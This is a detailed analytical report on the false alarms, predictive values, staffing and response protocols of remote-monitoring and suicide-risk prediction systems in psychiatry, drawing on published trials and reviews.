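False positive rates varied widely across the three test groups, each with five healthy people and five with bipolar disorder. Hassantabar and colleagues report rates of 47.1%, 1.0% and 2.1%, so the average of 16.7% is far from the rate in any one group. The table below applies each group's rates to the clinic of 1,000 people, again assuming 20 onsets a week and one test per person.

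| Test group | False positive rate | Sensitivity | False alerts a week | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 97.2% | 462 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 65.7% | 10 | 57% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.9% | 21 | 42% |
| Average | 16.7% | 79.3% | 164 | 9% |

A clinic that planned for 164 false alerts a week could get 10 or 462.

The false positive rate depends on the network as well as the people in each group, because the team trained a separate network for each division of the participants. The network with the 47.1% false positive rate also missed very few bipolar windows, so it was probably biased towards a bipolar label for everyone. The published figures aren't enough to tell how many of its false positives came from that bias and how many came from healthy people who happened to resemble patients.

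The effect of a vote in the first group depends on how the errors were distributed among the five healthy people. Suppose each person supplied the same number of windows. If the network mislabelled all of one person's windows and about a third of everyone else's, a vote would misdiagnose only that person. If it mislabelled all the windows from two people and about 12% of those from the other three, a vote would misdiagnose two.

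### A perfect score on seven people

MHDeep's 100% accuracy per person for depression appears to come from a single test group, with no false alarms among five healthy people and no missed cases among two people with depression.

A network that wrongly flags 45% of healthy people would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms among five of them (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 45%. In the clinic of 1,000, a 45% rate would mean 441 false alerts a week. The two correct results among depressed people are even less informative, since they are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 22%.

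The paper does not specify whether the 100% refers to one test group or to all three. If it covers 15 different healthy people, the upper bound on the false positive rate drops to 18%, which is still too high for routine use. To show that the rate is below 1%, a study would need about 300 healthy people and no false alarms. Those people would also have to resemble the ones who will wear the device.

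### Suicide

Models that predict suicide do not have unusually high error rates. When Spittal and colleagues pooled studies that followed groups of people over time, the models had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide, a specificity of 95%, and a likelihood ratio of 9.9. That ratio is close to the one in the clinic example, but suicide is far rarer than relapse. These models use medical records and registers rather than sensor data.

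Spittal and colleagues calculated what a likelihood ratio of 10 would mean in different groups.

| Outcome and group | Base rate over one year | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
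| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In the studies themselves, where about 0.7% of people died by suicide in a year, the predictive value was 6%. The models had classed more than half of the people who died by suicide as low risk. The review probably overestimates the models' performance, because it used the best-fitting model and the longest follow-up when a study reported several. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

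An earlier review, *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), found the same pattern in 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Overall accuracy was good, but for most models no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

A year is much too long a period for an alert meant to prompt immediate action, and shorter periods lower the base rate further. For example, Spittal and colleagues report that 6.5% of patients self-harm within a year of psychiatric discharge, but 2.1% do so within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice the figure from the pooled studies, shortening the period from a year to four weeks lowers the positive predictive value from 58% to 30%.

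The effect is larger for deaths. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports on a newer model that flagged the 5% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk. Of those flagged, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, 0.39% within 30 days and 0.19% within seven days. The model caught between 34% and 45% of deaths at every period tested, so it did not become much worse at finding them over shorter periods. But deaths within a week are very rare, even in this group, so there would be about 530 false seven-day alerts for each correct one. The base rate would be even lower for a wearable meant to detect danger on a particular night.

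A smaller share of alerts are false when a model predicts suicide attempts instead of deaths. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of patients with scores in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. The AUC was about 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths, so the two models ranked patients almost equally well, but their predictive values differed twentyfold.

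That contrast explains much of the disagreement about whether suicide prediction works. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 167 models and argues that blanket criticism of their performance is not based on evidence. In tests on new data, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to that of models used in heart disease. Five models also gave reasonably accurate probabilities, though two members of the review team had helped develop one of them. But AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a high AUC doesn't show that most alerts will be correct, and critics who cite low predictive values are right about that.

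Only 8% of the models in the review were tested on outside data. One of the better models for suicide death overestimated the risk by a factor of two to four among the highest-scoring 0.5% of cases, which is where the alerts would come from. Many studies also counted visits instead of people, so one death could count as a correct prediction for each of several visits in the preceding 90 days. Continuous monitoring makes this problem worse, because a month of daily alerts before one relapse can count as 30 correct predictions.

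### When a low predictive value is acceptable

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that a low predictive value may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. A phone call to someone who was never going to attempt suicide may still help with depression or prevent an accidental death. They accept that many false positives could make clinicians less attentive, but think the acceptable number depends on what happens after the alert.

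Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, simulated American adults with a primary care doctor. Everyone flagged had an extra appointment costing $76 and was then offered either safety planning with follow-up calls, at $96 a year, or cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088. The team counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

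For suicide death, a predictive value of 0.07% was enough for the calls and about 0.2% was enough for therapy. For suicide attempts, the thresholds were 0.8% for the calls and 1.7% for therapy. Ross and colleagues compare these thresholds with those in preventive medicine, where American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk passes 0.6% to 2%. Several existing suicide models meet the threshold for calls.

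The thresholds are low because suicide does so much harm and a call costs little. At the 0.07% threshold, about one flagged person in 1,400 would die by suicide within the year without help. The simulation assumed that calls reduce attempts by 17%, so a programme would have to flag roughly 8,400 people to prevent one death. That may well be worthwhile if the others lose only a little time.

It is unclear whether they do. Ross and colleagues found no data from primary care on harms such as stigma, or on side benefits, and left both out. Their estimates of how well the interventions work come mostly from people who had sought emergency help, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues think the results justify pilot studies but not a large-scale programme.

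The simulation also runs in yearly steps, so its thresholds are a poor fit for continuous monitoring. In the clinic of 1,000, the 67 false alerts a week would cost about $5,000 in extra appointments, or about $260,000 a year. Each well person would average three or four unnecessary appointments a year. Even if one such appointment a year costs little, repeated ones may be expensive and harmful.

Spittal and colleagues object on different grounds. Ross and colleagues found that calls could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of only 17%, but such a programme would offer nothing to the other 83% of people who go on to attempt suicide. Spittal and colleagues would rather offer every patient treated in hospital for self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare, with no risk score. Their argument is persuasive for such a small and vulnerable group, but it is less useful to a service that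 monitors thousands of people and can't telephone all of them every week.

*Suicide prediction models* (2019) proposes judging a tool by its net benefit for a specific decision instead of by its predictive value alone. At its simplest, the benefit of the correct alerts must exceed the harm of the false ones. At a predictive value of 17%, there are nearly five false alerts for each correct one, so the harm of a false alert must be less than about a fifth of the benefit of a correct one. For the veterans' seven-day predictions, the limit is about one 530th. The limit is even lower when compared with the harm of a death, because the response to a correct alert may not work. If calls prevent 17% of deaths, each false alert must do less than about one 3,000th as much harm as a death. A friendly phone call could meet that standard, but an unnecessary hospital admission would be much harder to justify.

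## Who reviews the alerts and how quickly

The choice of reviewer affects how much harm a false alert does and how soon a patient who is ill gets help. A service can choose from at least seven kinds of reviewer, and several can share the work.

| Reviewer | Knowledge of the patient | What the reviewer can do | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Knows the history, the treatment and what the patient is like when well | Assess the patient, change medication, arrange admission | Usually off duty; an on-call colleague may never have met the patient |
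| Care coordinator | Often knows the patient and can read the record | Ring, assess safety, bring an appointment forward, ask a prescriber to act | Usually off duty |
| 24-hour monitoring centre | Has the record at best | Ring, make a brief safety assessment, bring in an on-call clinician, call emergency services | On duty |
| Research staff | Have the study data and sometimes the record | Ring, assess risk, go over a safety plan, refer | Depends on the study; often off duty |
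| Peer support worker, who draws on their own experience of mental illness | Knows what the patient has said in regular conversations | Talk the change over, encourage self-help, tell clinical staff | Usually off duty |
| Vendor's staff | Have the sensor data, perhaps without a name | Look for a technical fault, pass the alert on | Depends on the contract |
| Patient or relative | May know the explanation at once | Explain the change or seek help | Often available, but the patient may be too ill to judge and the relative asleep |

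A clinic that keeps office hours is open about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the staff who know a patient best are away three quarters of the time.

Psychiatrists who receive alerts often overrule them. In ITAREPS, an earlier monitoring programme for schizophrenia, psychiatrists received an alert when a patient scored badly enough on a weekly text-message questionnaire, and were then supposed to raise the patient's medication by 20% within 24 hours. *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2020) reports that adherence to this rule was only 39% in the randomised trial, largely because it conflicted with psychiatrists' judgement. Adherence improved in a later study in which nurses helped to assess the warning signs. Low adherence isn't necessarily bad, because if most alerts are false, raising the dose after every one would give extra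 medication to many people who are well.

A vendor's staff may have detailed data about a patient's sleep without knowing who the patient is. Health Rhythms, the company behind the Rhythms phone system, received a code in place of each patient's name and did not collect home addresses. In an emergency, its role was to page the hospital group's monitoring centre. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* describes another commercial programme, from Ginger.io, that alerts both users and their health care providers to changes in depression.

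### The Rhythms trial

Epperson and colleagues describe round-the-clock review in unusual detail. They monitored 104 outpatients of the University of Colorado's psychiatry department for six weeks each. About two thirds had major depression, and most of the others had bipolar disorder. The monitoring software, Rhythms, ran inside the app that patients already used for their health records. Each day, Rhythms turned phone data on location, movement and screen use into 65 measures, such as time spent at home.

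Fifteen fixed rules based on these measures determined when the patient received questionnaires. One rule sent them when a person with major depression had spent long hours at home for more than seven days. A separate model estimated the chance that the patient would score above 10 on the PHQ-9 depression scale. If the chance was high and no questionnaire confirmed it, a medium-level alert appeared on a dashboard. The procedures for calling patients covered only the two higher levels, urgent and emergent (meaning an emergency).

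| | Urgent | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicide questions** | Thoughts of suicide that include a method, without intent | Some intent to act, a specific plan, or any past suicidal act or preparation |
| **Mania scale (0 to 20)** | A score of 11 or more, or an answer reporting a frequent or extreme drop in the need for sleep | A score above 11 and the most extreme answer about sleep |
| **Depression and anxiety scales** | A rise into the severe range | None |
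| **Phone data (bipolar disorder only)** | A 40% drop in sleep, or no sleep for two days | None |
| **Response** | Up to three calls within 24 hours | A call within 15 minutes; after three failed attempts, a welfare check |

The clinic's care coordinator handled urgent alerts during office hours and could discuss a change of medication or an earlier appointment with the patient. The hospital group's Virtual Behavioral Health Center handled urgent alerts at night, at weekends and on holidays, and emergent alerts at all times. Its monitor made a brief safety assessment, offered a conversation with an on-call clinician, and referred the patient back to their usual provider if appropriate.

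For an emergent alert, the monitor's pager beeped every five minutes until the monitor acknowledged the alert in the health record. This guards against unread alerts, which can cause legal as well as clinical problems. If three attempts to reach the patient failed, the monitor had to ask the emergency services for a welfare check, which has its own risks.

Monitoring produced 19 urgent alerts and two emergent ones over 16 weeks. Staff made every call on time. Eleven of the urgent alerts arrived during office hours, and no day had more than three alerts. Neither emergent alert led to an emergency room referral or an in-person check.

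One of the emergent alerts came from a patient who reported going all day and night without sleep and not feeling tired. The other came from a patient who answered "yes" when asked whether they had ever done anything to end their life. The question has no time limit, so an attempt 20 years ago could set off the pager just as one last night would. The software could avoid this by asking for a date or comparing the answer with earlier ones.

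Fifteen urgent alerts involved suicidal thoughts, 12 involved severe anxiety and three involved the mania scale; some had more than one trigger. Epperson and colleagues list no alert from the two sleep rules, the only ones that could prompt a call without a questionnaire. The trial therefore tested how staff respond to patients' answers, many of which the phone data had prompted. It provides almost no evidence about calls made on passive data alone.

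The patients were also fairly stable. All were in treatment, and their average depression score at the start was 6.5 out of 27, which is mild. Epperson and colleagues infer from the lack of adverse outcomes that the thresholds were sensitive enough, but they did not systematically count missed episodes, and 104 such patients would be expected to have few adverse outcomes in six weeks anyway. Health Rhythms paid for part of the study. Five authors, including Epperson, hold equity in the company, and a sixth is an investor.

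Patients mostly reacted well. One who disliked bothering people was glad that the provider had made contact first. At the start of the trial, though, everyone who completed a questionnaire got a message that someone might call, and one participant who had gone out without a phone was alarmed that they might miss the call. The team changed the system to send the message only to patients whose answers had raised an alert.

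### Patients who do not answer

The Colorado trial never had to use its last resort, but other trials had more trouble reaching people. Their alerts came from questionnaires too.

*The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) covers 80 adults who used a phone app for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. A clinician on the study team had to follow up each alert by phone within 24 hours. Eleven people triggered 12 alerts, ten of which were about thoughts of death or suicide. The clinicians reached all but one person within hours and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk.

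The person the team could not reach was still responding to notifications and doing the exercises in the app. The team decided that this did not meet the criteria for calling the emergency contact, withdrew the person from the study and emailed them a list of services. App activity is weak evidence of safety, but it gives a reviewer more information than three unanswered calls alone. The trial had excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the previous month, and more than a quarter of the expected answers to the suicide question were missing, so an ordinary clinic would probably see more than 12 alerts.

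In *Suicide risk and REDCap*, Brenner, Sullan and colleagues (2026) counted every attempt to contact participants in two American trials. The team set up REDCap, a widely used online survey program, to flag worrying answers. Licensed clinicians then rang the participants, but only on business days.

| | Sailors | Veterans with depression or suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 279 | 69 |
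| Alerts | 55 | 200 |
| Attempts to reach someone | 55 | 125 |
| Reached on the first call | 18 | 73 |
| Reached on the second or third call | 20 | 16 |
| Never reached | 17 (31%) | 36 (29%) |
| Risk judged on the call | 18 increased, 20 not increased | 1 high, 5 intermediate, 83 low |

The clinicians decided against calling after 75 of the veterans' alerts. If they judged a veteran to be at low risk on the first call, they treated that veteran's scores as a baseline and called again only if the scores rose. They also had access to medical records, which they checked before the first call to see whether the veteran was in treatment and had a safety plan.

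Repeat calls seem to help. Of the 37 sailors who missed the first call, 20 answered a later one. Of the 52 veterans who missed the first call, clinicians tried 22 again and reached 16, but did not try the other 30 again. Brenner and colleagues explain that new information sometimes made another call unnecessary, and that in some cases the voicemail box was full or not set up and the scores did not suggest imminent danger. These reasons are sensible, but a second call might have reached many of the 30.

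### How many reviewers a service needs

Rhythms monitored 104 people for six weeks each and produced 21 alerts, or about one per 30 person-weeks. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 patients would produce about 340 alerts a week, 32 of them emergent.

This figure is rough because it is based on only 21 alerts, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 210 to 510 a week. Epperson and colleagues also report that monitoring covered an average of 64 people during the 16 weeks. That is 1,024 person-weeks, which would lower the estimate to about 205 alerts a week. Many patients kept using the app after their six weeks, which may explain the difference.

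The type of patient and the threshold matter much more. The next table applies the alert rates of five programmes to 10,000 patients. It assumes everyone stayed for the whole trial, taken as an average of 18 weeks for the body dysmorphic disorder app, 12 for the sailors and 14 for the veterans. The figure for MoodMon, the Polish voice-monitoring system, counts each day with an alert separately.

| Programme | Person-weeks per alert | Alerts a week for 10,000 patients |
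|---|---|---|
| Body dysmorphic disorder app | 120 | 80 |
| Sailors | 61 | 160 |
| Rhythms | 30 | 340 |
| Veterans | 5 | 2,100 |
| MoodMon | 3 | 3,300 |

A manager who planned with the wrong programme's rate could be out by a factor of 40.

Clinicians also made more than one call per alert on average, about 2.1 per attempt to reach a sailor and 1.2 per attempt to reach a veteran, so 340 alerts would mean between 420 and 720 calls. None of these trials gives the time spent per alert. If reading the record, calling, talking and writing a note take 45 minutes, 340 alerts take 255 hours. A full-time employee might have 30 hours a week for this work after leave, training and breaks, so following up the alerts alone would occupy eight or nine people.

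The 15-minute deadline adds to this, because somebody has to be free when an emergent alert arrives. In Colorado, 58% of urgent alerts came during office hours. If all 340 alerts followed that pattern, those arriving in office hours would occupy about four reviewers. The rest would take 107 of the 128 hours outside office hours, so a single reviewer would be busy 84% of the time and usually unavailable when an emergent alert arrived. With four reviewers during office hours and two at other times, the service would need about 14 full-time staff.

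At MoodMon's alert rate, the 45-minute reviews alone would take more than 80 staff. A service could reduce the staffing it needs by combining alerts from successive days into one case. If a small team had to keep up with the separate alerts, the reviewers would probably start skimming, a problem known as alert fatigue.

A small clinic with 300 patients would get about ten alerts a week, which is less than eight hours' work, but keeping one person on duty at all times takes between five and six full-time staff. The clinic can share a monitoring centre with others or tell patients plainly that nobody reads alerts at night. Colorado's centre already existed, so the Rhythms trial doesn't show what it would cost to set one up. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* warns that safety standards from small trials may not suit large online programmes, and these figures support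 that.

### Peer workers in the EMPOWER trial

Some alerts can wait longer than 15 minutes for an answer. *The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a slower arrangement in Glasgow and Melbourne. The trial randomised eight community mental health services to offer either the EMPOWER app (42 patients) or usual care (31 patients). All 73 patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed in the past two years.

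The app relied on self-report and collected no passive data. Every day it asked at least 22 questions on topics including mood, anxiety, psychotic experiences and fear of relapse. Software established each patient's usual range over four weeks and emailed the research team a "check-in prompt" when answers departed far enough from it. A mental health nurse or a psychologist looked at the patient's recent answers and aimed to respond within 24 hours or by the next working day. If the conversation with the patient raised concerns, the nurse or psychologist could inform the patient's care coordinator, who could arrange more support.

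Three peer support workers helped patients set up the app and rang them about once a fortnight to discuss what they had noticed and what else was going on, such as stressful events. Clinical staff remained responsible for triage, but the team learned to make the prompts part of these conversations, according to the full trial report, *Digital smartphone intervention to recognise and manage early warning signs in schizophrenia* (2022). A peer worker who has spoken to someone every two weeks for months is well placed to know whether a bad week is unusual for that person. Fortnightly calls are too infrequent to catch an emergency, so peer workers can supplement clinical review but can't replace it.

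The weak point was the handover to the patient's own team. The protocol did not say what that team should do or by when. Many care coordinators left during the trial, and patients said they showed coordinators the app's data between "rarely" and "sometimes" on average. Gumley and colleagues had expected the app to improve shared decisions between patients and clinicians, but they conclude that the results did not support this. They also report that staff had worried beforehand about extra work, and patients about unhelpful responses in a crisis.

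Eight of 33 patients with the app relapsed within a year, compared with 13 of 28 in usual care. This is encouraging, but Gumley and colleagues warn that a feasibility trial of this size cannot show effectiveness. More people also withdrew from the app group than from usual care. Even if the benefit is real, the trial can't separate the effects of the peer workers, the triage and the app's self-help messages.

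### Published advice on response times

The main published guidance comes from suicide research. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel that included scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. The panel met for a day between two rounds of questions, and 21 members answered the final survey. Consensus required 70% agreement.

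All the panel members thought researchers should tell participants not to rely on the monitoring to keep them safe. They also all agreed that participants should know who will see their data and that their answers may lead to contact or a breach of confidentiality. At least 90% wanted participants to know how often someone checks the data, whom to contact in a crisis, that the technology can fail, and that an alarming answer won't automatically put them in hospital. Fewer (76%) supported telling participants exactly what monitoring and interventions to expect, because some experts feared this would make the monitoring less effective.

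Of the experts, 94% said that a team should respond within 24 hours of learning that someone is at imminent risk, and 72% said within 12 hours. Only 22% wanted a six-hour limit. The experts wanted a person, not just an automated message, to contact anyone at high risk. They split evenly on whether to ask the emergency services for a welfare check.

The 12 hours start when the team learns of the risk, which may be long after the participant reports it. If the technology can't alert the team in real time, the consensus is to read the data at least every weekday. If a participant reports at 6 p.m. on Friday that they intend to die, a team following this guidance could read the answer at 9 a.m. on Monday and call at 9 p.m., 75 hours after the report. A service that advertises a 12-hour response should specify when the 12 hours start.

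Studies differ widely in how fast they respond to alerts and what they do if nobody answers. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, trained master's students contacted participants within 15 minutes of a warning, and contacted the participant's parents if they got no response in 15 minutes. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, a study of sexual and gender minority youth, staff had 12 hours to phone and notified an emergency contact after two hours of failed attempts. In *Measuring Mental Health in 2 Brazilian University Centers*, researchers plan to pass the alert to a separate health care team, which will call once a day for three days if the first call fails.

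### Whether researchers must respond at all

Some researchers choose not to respond in real time. *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, repeatedly gives participants crisis numbers but does not monitor the data for danger. The researchers' reasons are that the phones upload data only over Wi-Fi and that experts disagree on how to identify acute risk. Nock and colleagues acknowledge that their own panel could not agree on how to define low, moderate, high or imminent risk.

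Another objection is that responding to alerts changes what people report. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* points out that calling participants every time they report self-harm would defeat the purpose of studying it, and might discourage them from reporting it. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, found that people do hold back. They asked American adults with recent suicidal thoughts to complete three phone surveys a day for 30 days. A moderate or high rating on either of two questions about wanting to die or taking one's life led to a call within 12 hours. If the participant didn't answer after three attempts, the team took no further action.

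Of the 81 people who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once. Among those who had considered doing so, 70% to 80% did not want the researchers to contact them, and at least half feared a welfare check. The researchers had told them beforehand that survey answers alone would not bring emergency services to their home.

The calls made little measurable difference. The team completed 78 with 33 people, and none led to a police visit or a hospital admission. When someone had reported stronger suicidal thoughts than usual, their next score, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 0.27 points lower if they had spoken to a researcher. Even so, about two thirds of participants said that a call had reduced their suicidal thinking at least somewhat. The researchers did not assign calls at random, so the people who took them may have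 differed from those who didn't.

This is a strong argument against calling everyone who reports a suicidal thought, but a weaker one against calling people who report a plan and intent to act. The surveys in Knorr and Ammerman's study did not ask about plans or intent, so the calls went to many people whose risk was unclear. A higher threshold would have spared some of them an unwanted call. Participants also suggested texting instead of calling and explaining more clearly which answers lead to contact.

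Researchers can tell volunteers that nobody is watching their data, but a clinic that offers monitoring as part of treatment gives patients reason to expect a response. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* reports that some ethics boards advise researchers not to collect warning signs they can't act on, and objects that this would limit what anyone can learn about suicidal crises in daily life. The boards' advice seems right for a clinic, which should not switch on an alert until it has someone to read it.

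The same paper discusses whether passive data, or an algorithm still in development, should ever trigger an intervention. The consensus panel based its advice on people who say they want to die, and a drop in someone's step count is much weaker evidence. Such a drop can justify asking the patient how they are, which is how Rhythms mostly used its phone data, but not sending an ambulance.

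## Checking and correcting false alarms

A clinic can prevent some false alarms by testing the software beforehand, adjusting it to each patient and choosing the alert threshold carefully. A short questionnaire can catch more before anyone calls the patient. Staff have to correct the rest afterwards, with the patient and in the medical record. The clinic of 1,000 people, which gets 14 correct and 67 false alerts a week, gives a rough idea of how much these steps can achieve.

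### Silent testing

Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee before the hospital tried showing clinicians the model's alerts. The model uses medical records, not sensor data. For 296 days, it calculated an adult's risk each time they registered for emergency care, a hospital stay or day surgery, about 392 times a day in total, and no clinician saw the results. The team then searched the hospital's diagnostic codes for suicide attempts within 30 days of discharge and read the charts to verify them.

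The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.80 in live use, and only 0.54 in the hospital's psychiatric service, which is close to chance. Walsh and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most psychiatric patients have the risk factors that the model relies on, there were few attempts, and treatment may prevent some of the attempts it predicts. All three would also apply to a wearable service for psychiatric patients. Without the silent test, the hospital might have relied on the development AUC for its psychiatric patients.

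A silent test of a wearable should also measure how much data goes missing, how many alerts there are and how late they arrive, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends. Four weeks of testing in the clinic of 1,000 would produce about 320 alerts, enough to estimate the proportion of correct alerts to within about four percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if many of the alerts concerned the same people.

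Someone still has to find out which alerts are correct. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported accuracy statistics, but far fewer described checking the output against patients' actual condition at the site. These trials have no formal guidelines, so a vendor's statement that a product has passed one means little without details.

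### Comparing people with themselves

A night nurse who sleeps until three in the afternoon looks ill compared with the average patient, but not compared with her own past month. Statistical process control is one way to use a personal baseline. Engineers developed it to detect when a production line drifts out of its normal range. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) applies it to daily ratings of negative mood.

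The software first calculates the person's average and standard deviation (the usual spread of the ratings) over a healthy baseline period. It converts each new rating into z, the number of standard deviations above that average, and then updates a running score:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × z

The system sends an alert when the score exceeds L × √(λ / (2 − λ)). Schreuder and colleagues set λ to 0.10 and L to 2.40, so the limit is 0.55.

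This rule requires a change to persist. Starting from a score of zero, a single bad day would raise an alert only if it were 5.5 standard deviations above average. Ignoring ordinary daily variation, a lasting rise of one standard deviation would raise an alert on the eighth day, and a rise of two on the fourth. In theory, a person who stays well has a false alarm about once in 370 days, which amounts to about 19 a week among 1,000 well people.

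Results from real sensor data are worse. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) analysed about a year of phone location data from 28 people, who had 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes. A psychologist interviewed them every two weeks, so the dates of the episodes are unusually reliable. The software tracked how many places each person visited, how often they moved between places and how long they stayed. None of the three measures met the team's target of detecting half the episodes with a specificity of 95%, even after the team tuned the settings on the same data.

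The target of 95% specificity was lenient. Guth and colleagues equate it with less than one false alarm a month, but a 5% false alarm rate over 30 days gives one and a half falsely flagged days. Their description is accurate only if consecutive flagged days count as one alarm.

The baseline can be wrong too. Guth and colleagues used a 28-day baseline, which started only after a clinician confirmed that the person was well. Schreuder and colleagues used 300 days for their simulated patients, but few clinics could wait that long. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, participants were already coming off antidepressants during the baseline period. If someone's restlessness was already rising during that period, the software would treat the increase as normal and could miss the relapse.

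Schreuder and colleagues also tested versions that allow for weekends and upsetting events. In simulations, these gave true warnings up to 16 days earlier without raising more false alarms. A clinic could let patients record a holiday or a bereavement so that the software can allow for it. But bereavement can also set off depression, and software that allows for distress after a death may be slow to detect it.

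Waiting for a change to persist has a similar drawback. In the Madrid study, Salom and colleagues found that their software worked best when it accumulated almost no evidence from earlier days. Its correct alerts gave only a few days' warning, which an eight-day wait would have used up. Persistence rules suit depression that develops over weeks, but not alerts about immediate danger.

### Choosing the threshold

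Lowering the alert threshold catches more episodes but raises more false alarms. To choose between thresholds, a clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one real episode. It can express this as the probability of illness at which action becomes worthwhile. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so for him, missing a cancer is four times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy.

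Net benefit uses those odds to subtract the harm of false alarms from the benefit of correct ones:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the clinic thinks a phone call is worthwhile if the chance of an episode is at least 5%. The odds are then 1 to 19, so 19 unnecessary calls cancel out one useful call. For the 1,000 patients, the net benefit of the alerts is 14/1,000 − 67/1,000 × 1/19, or about 0.0105, which is equivalent to finding 10.5 episodes per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Calling nobody has a net benefit of zero. Calling everybody would find all 20 episodes but disturb 980 well people, for a net benefit of about −0.032.

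If the response were a same-day visit by a crisis team, the clinic might set p at 20%. Net benefit would then be −0.003, so ignoring the alerts would be better than sending a team after each one. The two options break even when p is 17%, which is the share of alerts that are correct. If p is below about 0.7%, calling everybody is better than using the software.

The same formula can compare thresholds. Suppose the Madrid software's two settings performed as well in this clinic as they did originally. The stricter one would catch 8 of the 20 episodes with 49 false alarms, and the looser one would catch 12 with 98. The looser setting has the higher net benefit when p is below about 8%, and the stricter one does above that, so no single threshold is right for every response.

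Clinicians and patients may disagree about the threshold probability p, and no formula can settle that. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest plotting net benefit over a range of values of p and labelling that axis "preference". A patient who dreads calls from the clinic could reasonably ask for a higher threshold than one who lives alone and welcomes them.

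### A second check

The easiest way to double-check an alert is to examine the data that triggered it. According to *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which concerns remote monitoring for physical illness, false alerts often come from movement, a poor signal or a reading barely over the threshold. Software can look for all of these before it contacts anyone.

The next step is to ask the patient. The phone can send a questionnaire when the passive data look worrying, as in the Rhythms trial. Epperson and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for the PHQ-9 in major depression. If those figures hold for the clinic's 81 alerts, the questionnaire confirms about 12 of the 14 correct alerts and 8 of the 67 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 17% to about 61%, but the questionnaire misses about two real cases.

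| Probability at which action is worthwhile | Net benefit per 1,000: act on every alert | Net benefit per 1,000: act only if the questionnaire agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| 20% | −2.8 | 10.3 |

The questionnaire helps a lot when the response to an alert is burdensome. When the response is very light, such as a friendly text message, it does slight harm because the two real episodes it screens out matter more than the false alarms it removes. It also can't recover the six episodes that never raised an alert, so the alerts and questionnaire together find about 12 episodes in 20.

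The 88% is probably too high. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 people that put both figures at 85%, which would lower the share that are correct to 54%.

A larger problem is that the calculation treats the two tests as independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests are dependent, the second test's accuracy depends on the first test's result. Some of the 67 well people with false alerts have a new baby, a painful back or a bad cold, which can disturb their sleep and movement and also raise their PHQ-9 scores for poor sleep and tiredness. If the questionnaire wrongly confirmed 30% of the 67 instead of 12%, 20 false alerts would remain and 38% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

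Dependence between the two tests can also help, because an episode severe enough to alter someone's movements may also produce a high PHQ-9 score. The questionnaire might then miss fewer than two real cases. But PHQ-9 scores can lag behind symptoms, so it could miss more cases if the episodes began only a few days earlier. A clinic can find out which effect is larger only by giving both tests to the same patients.

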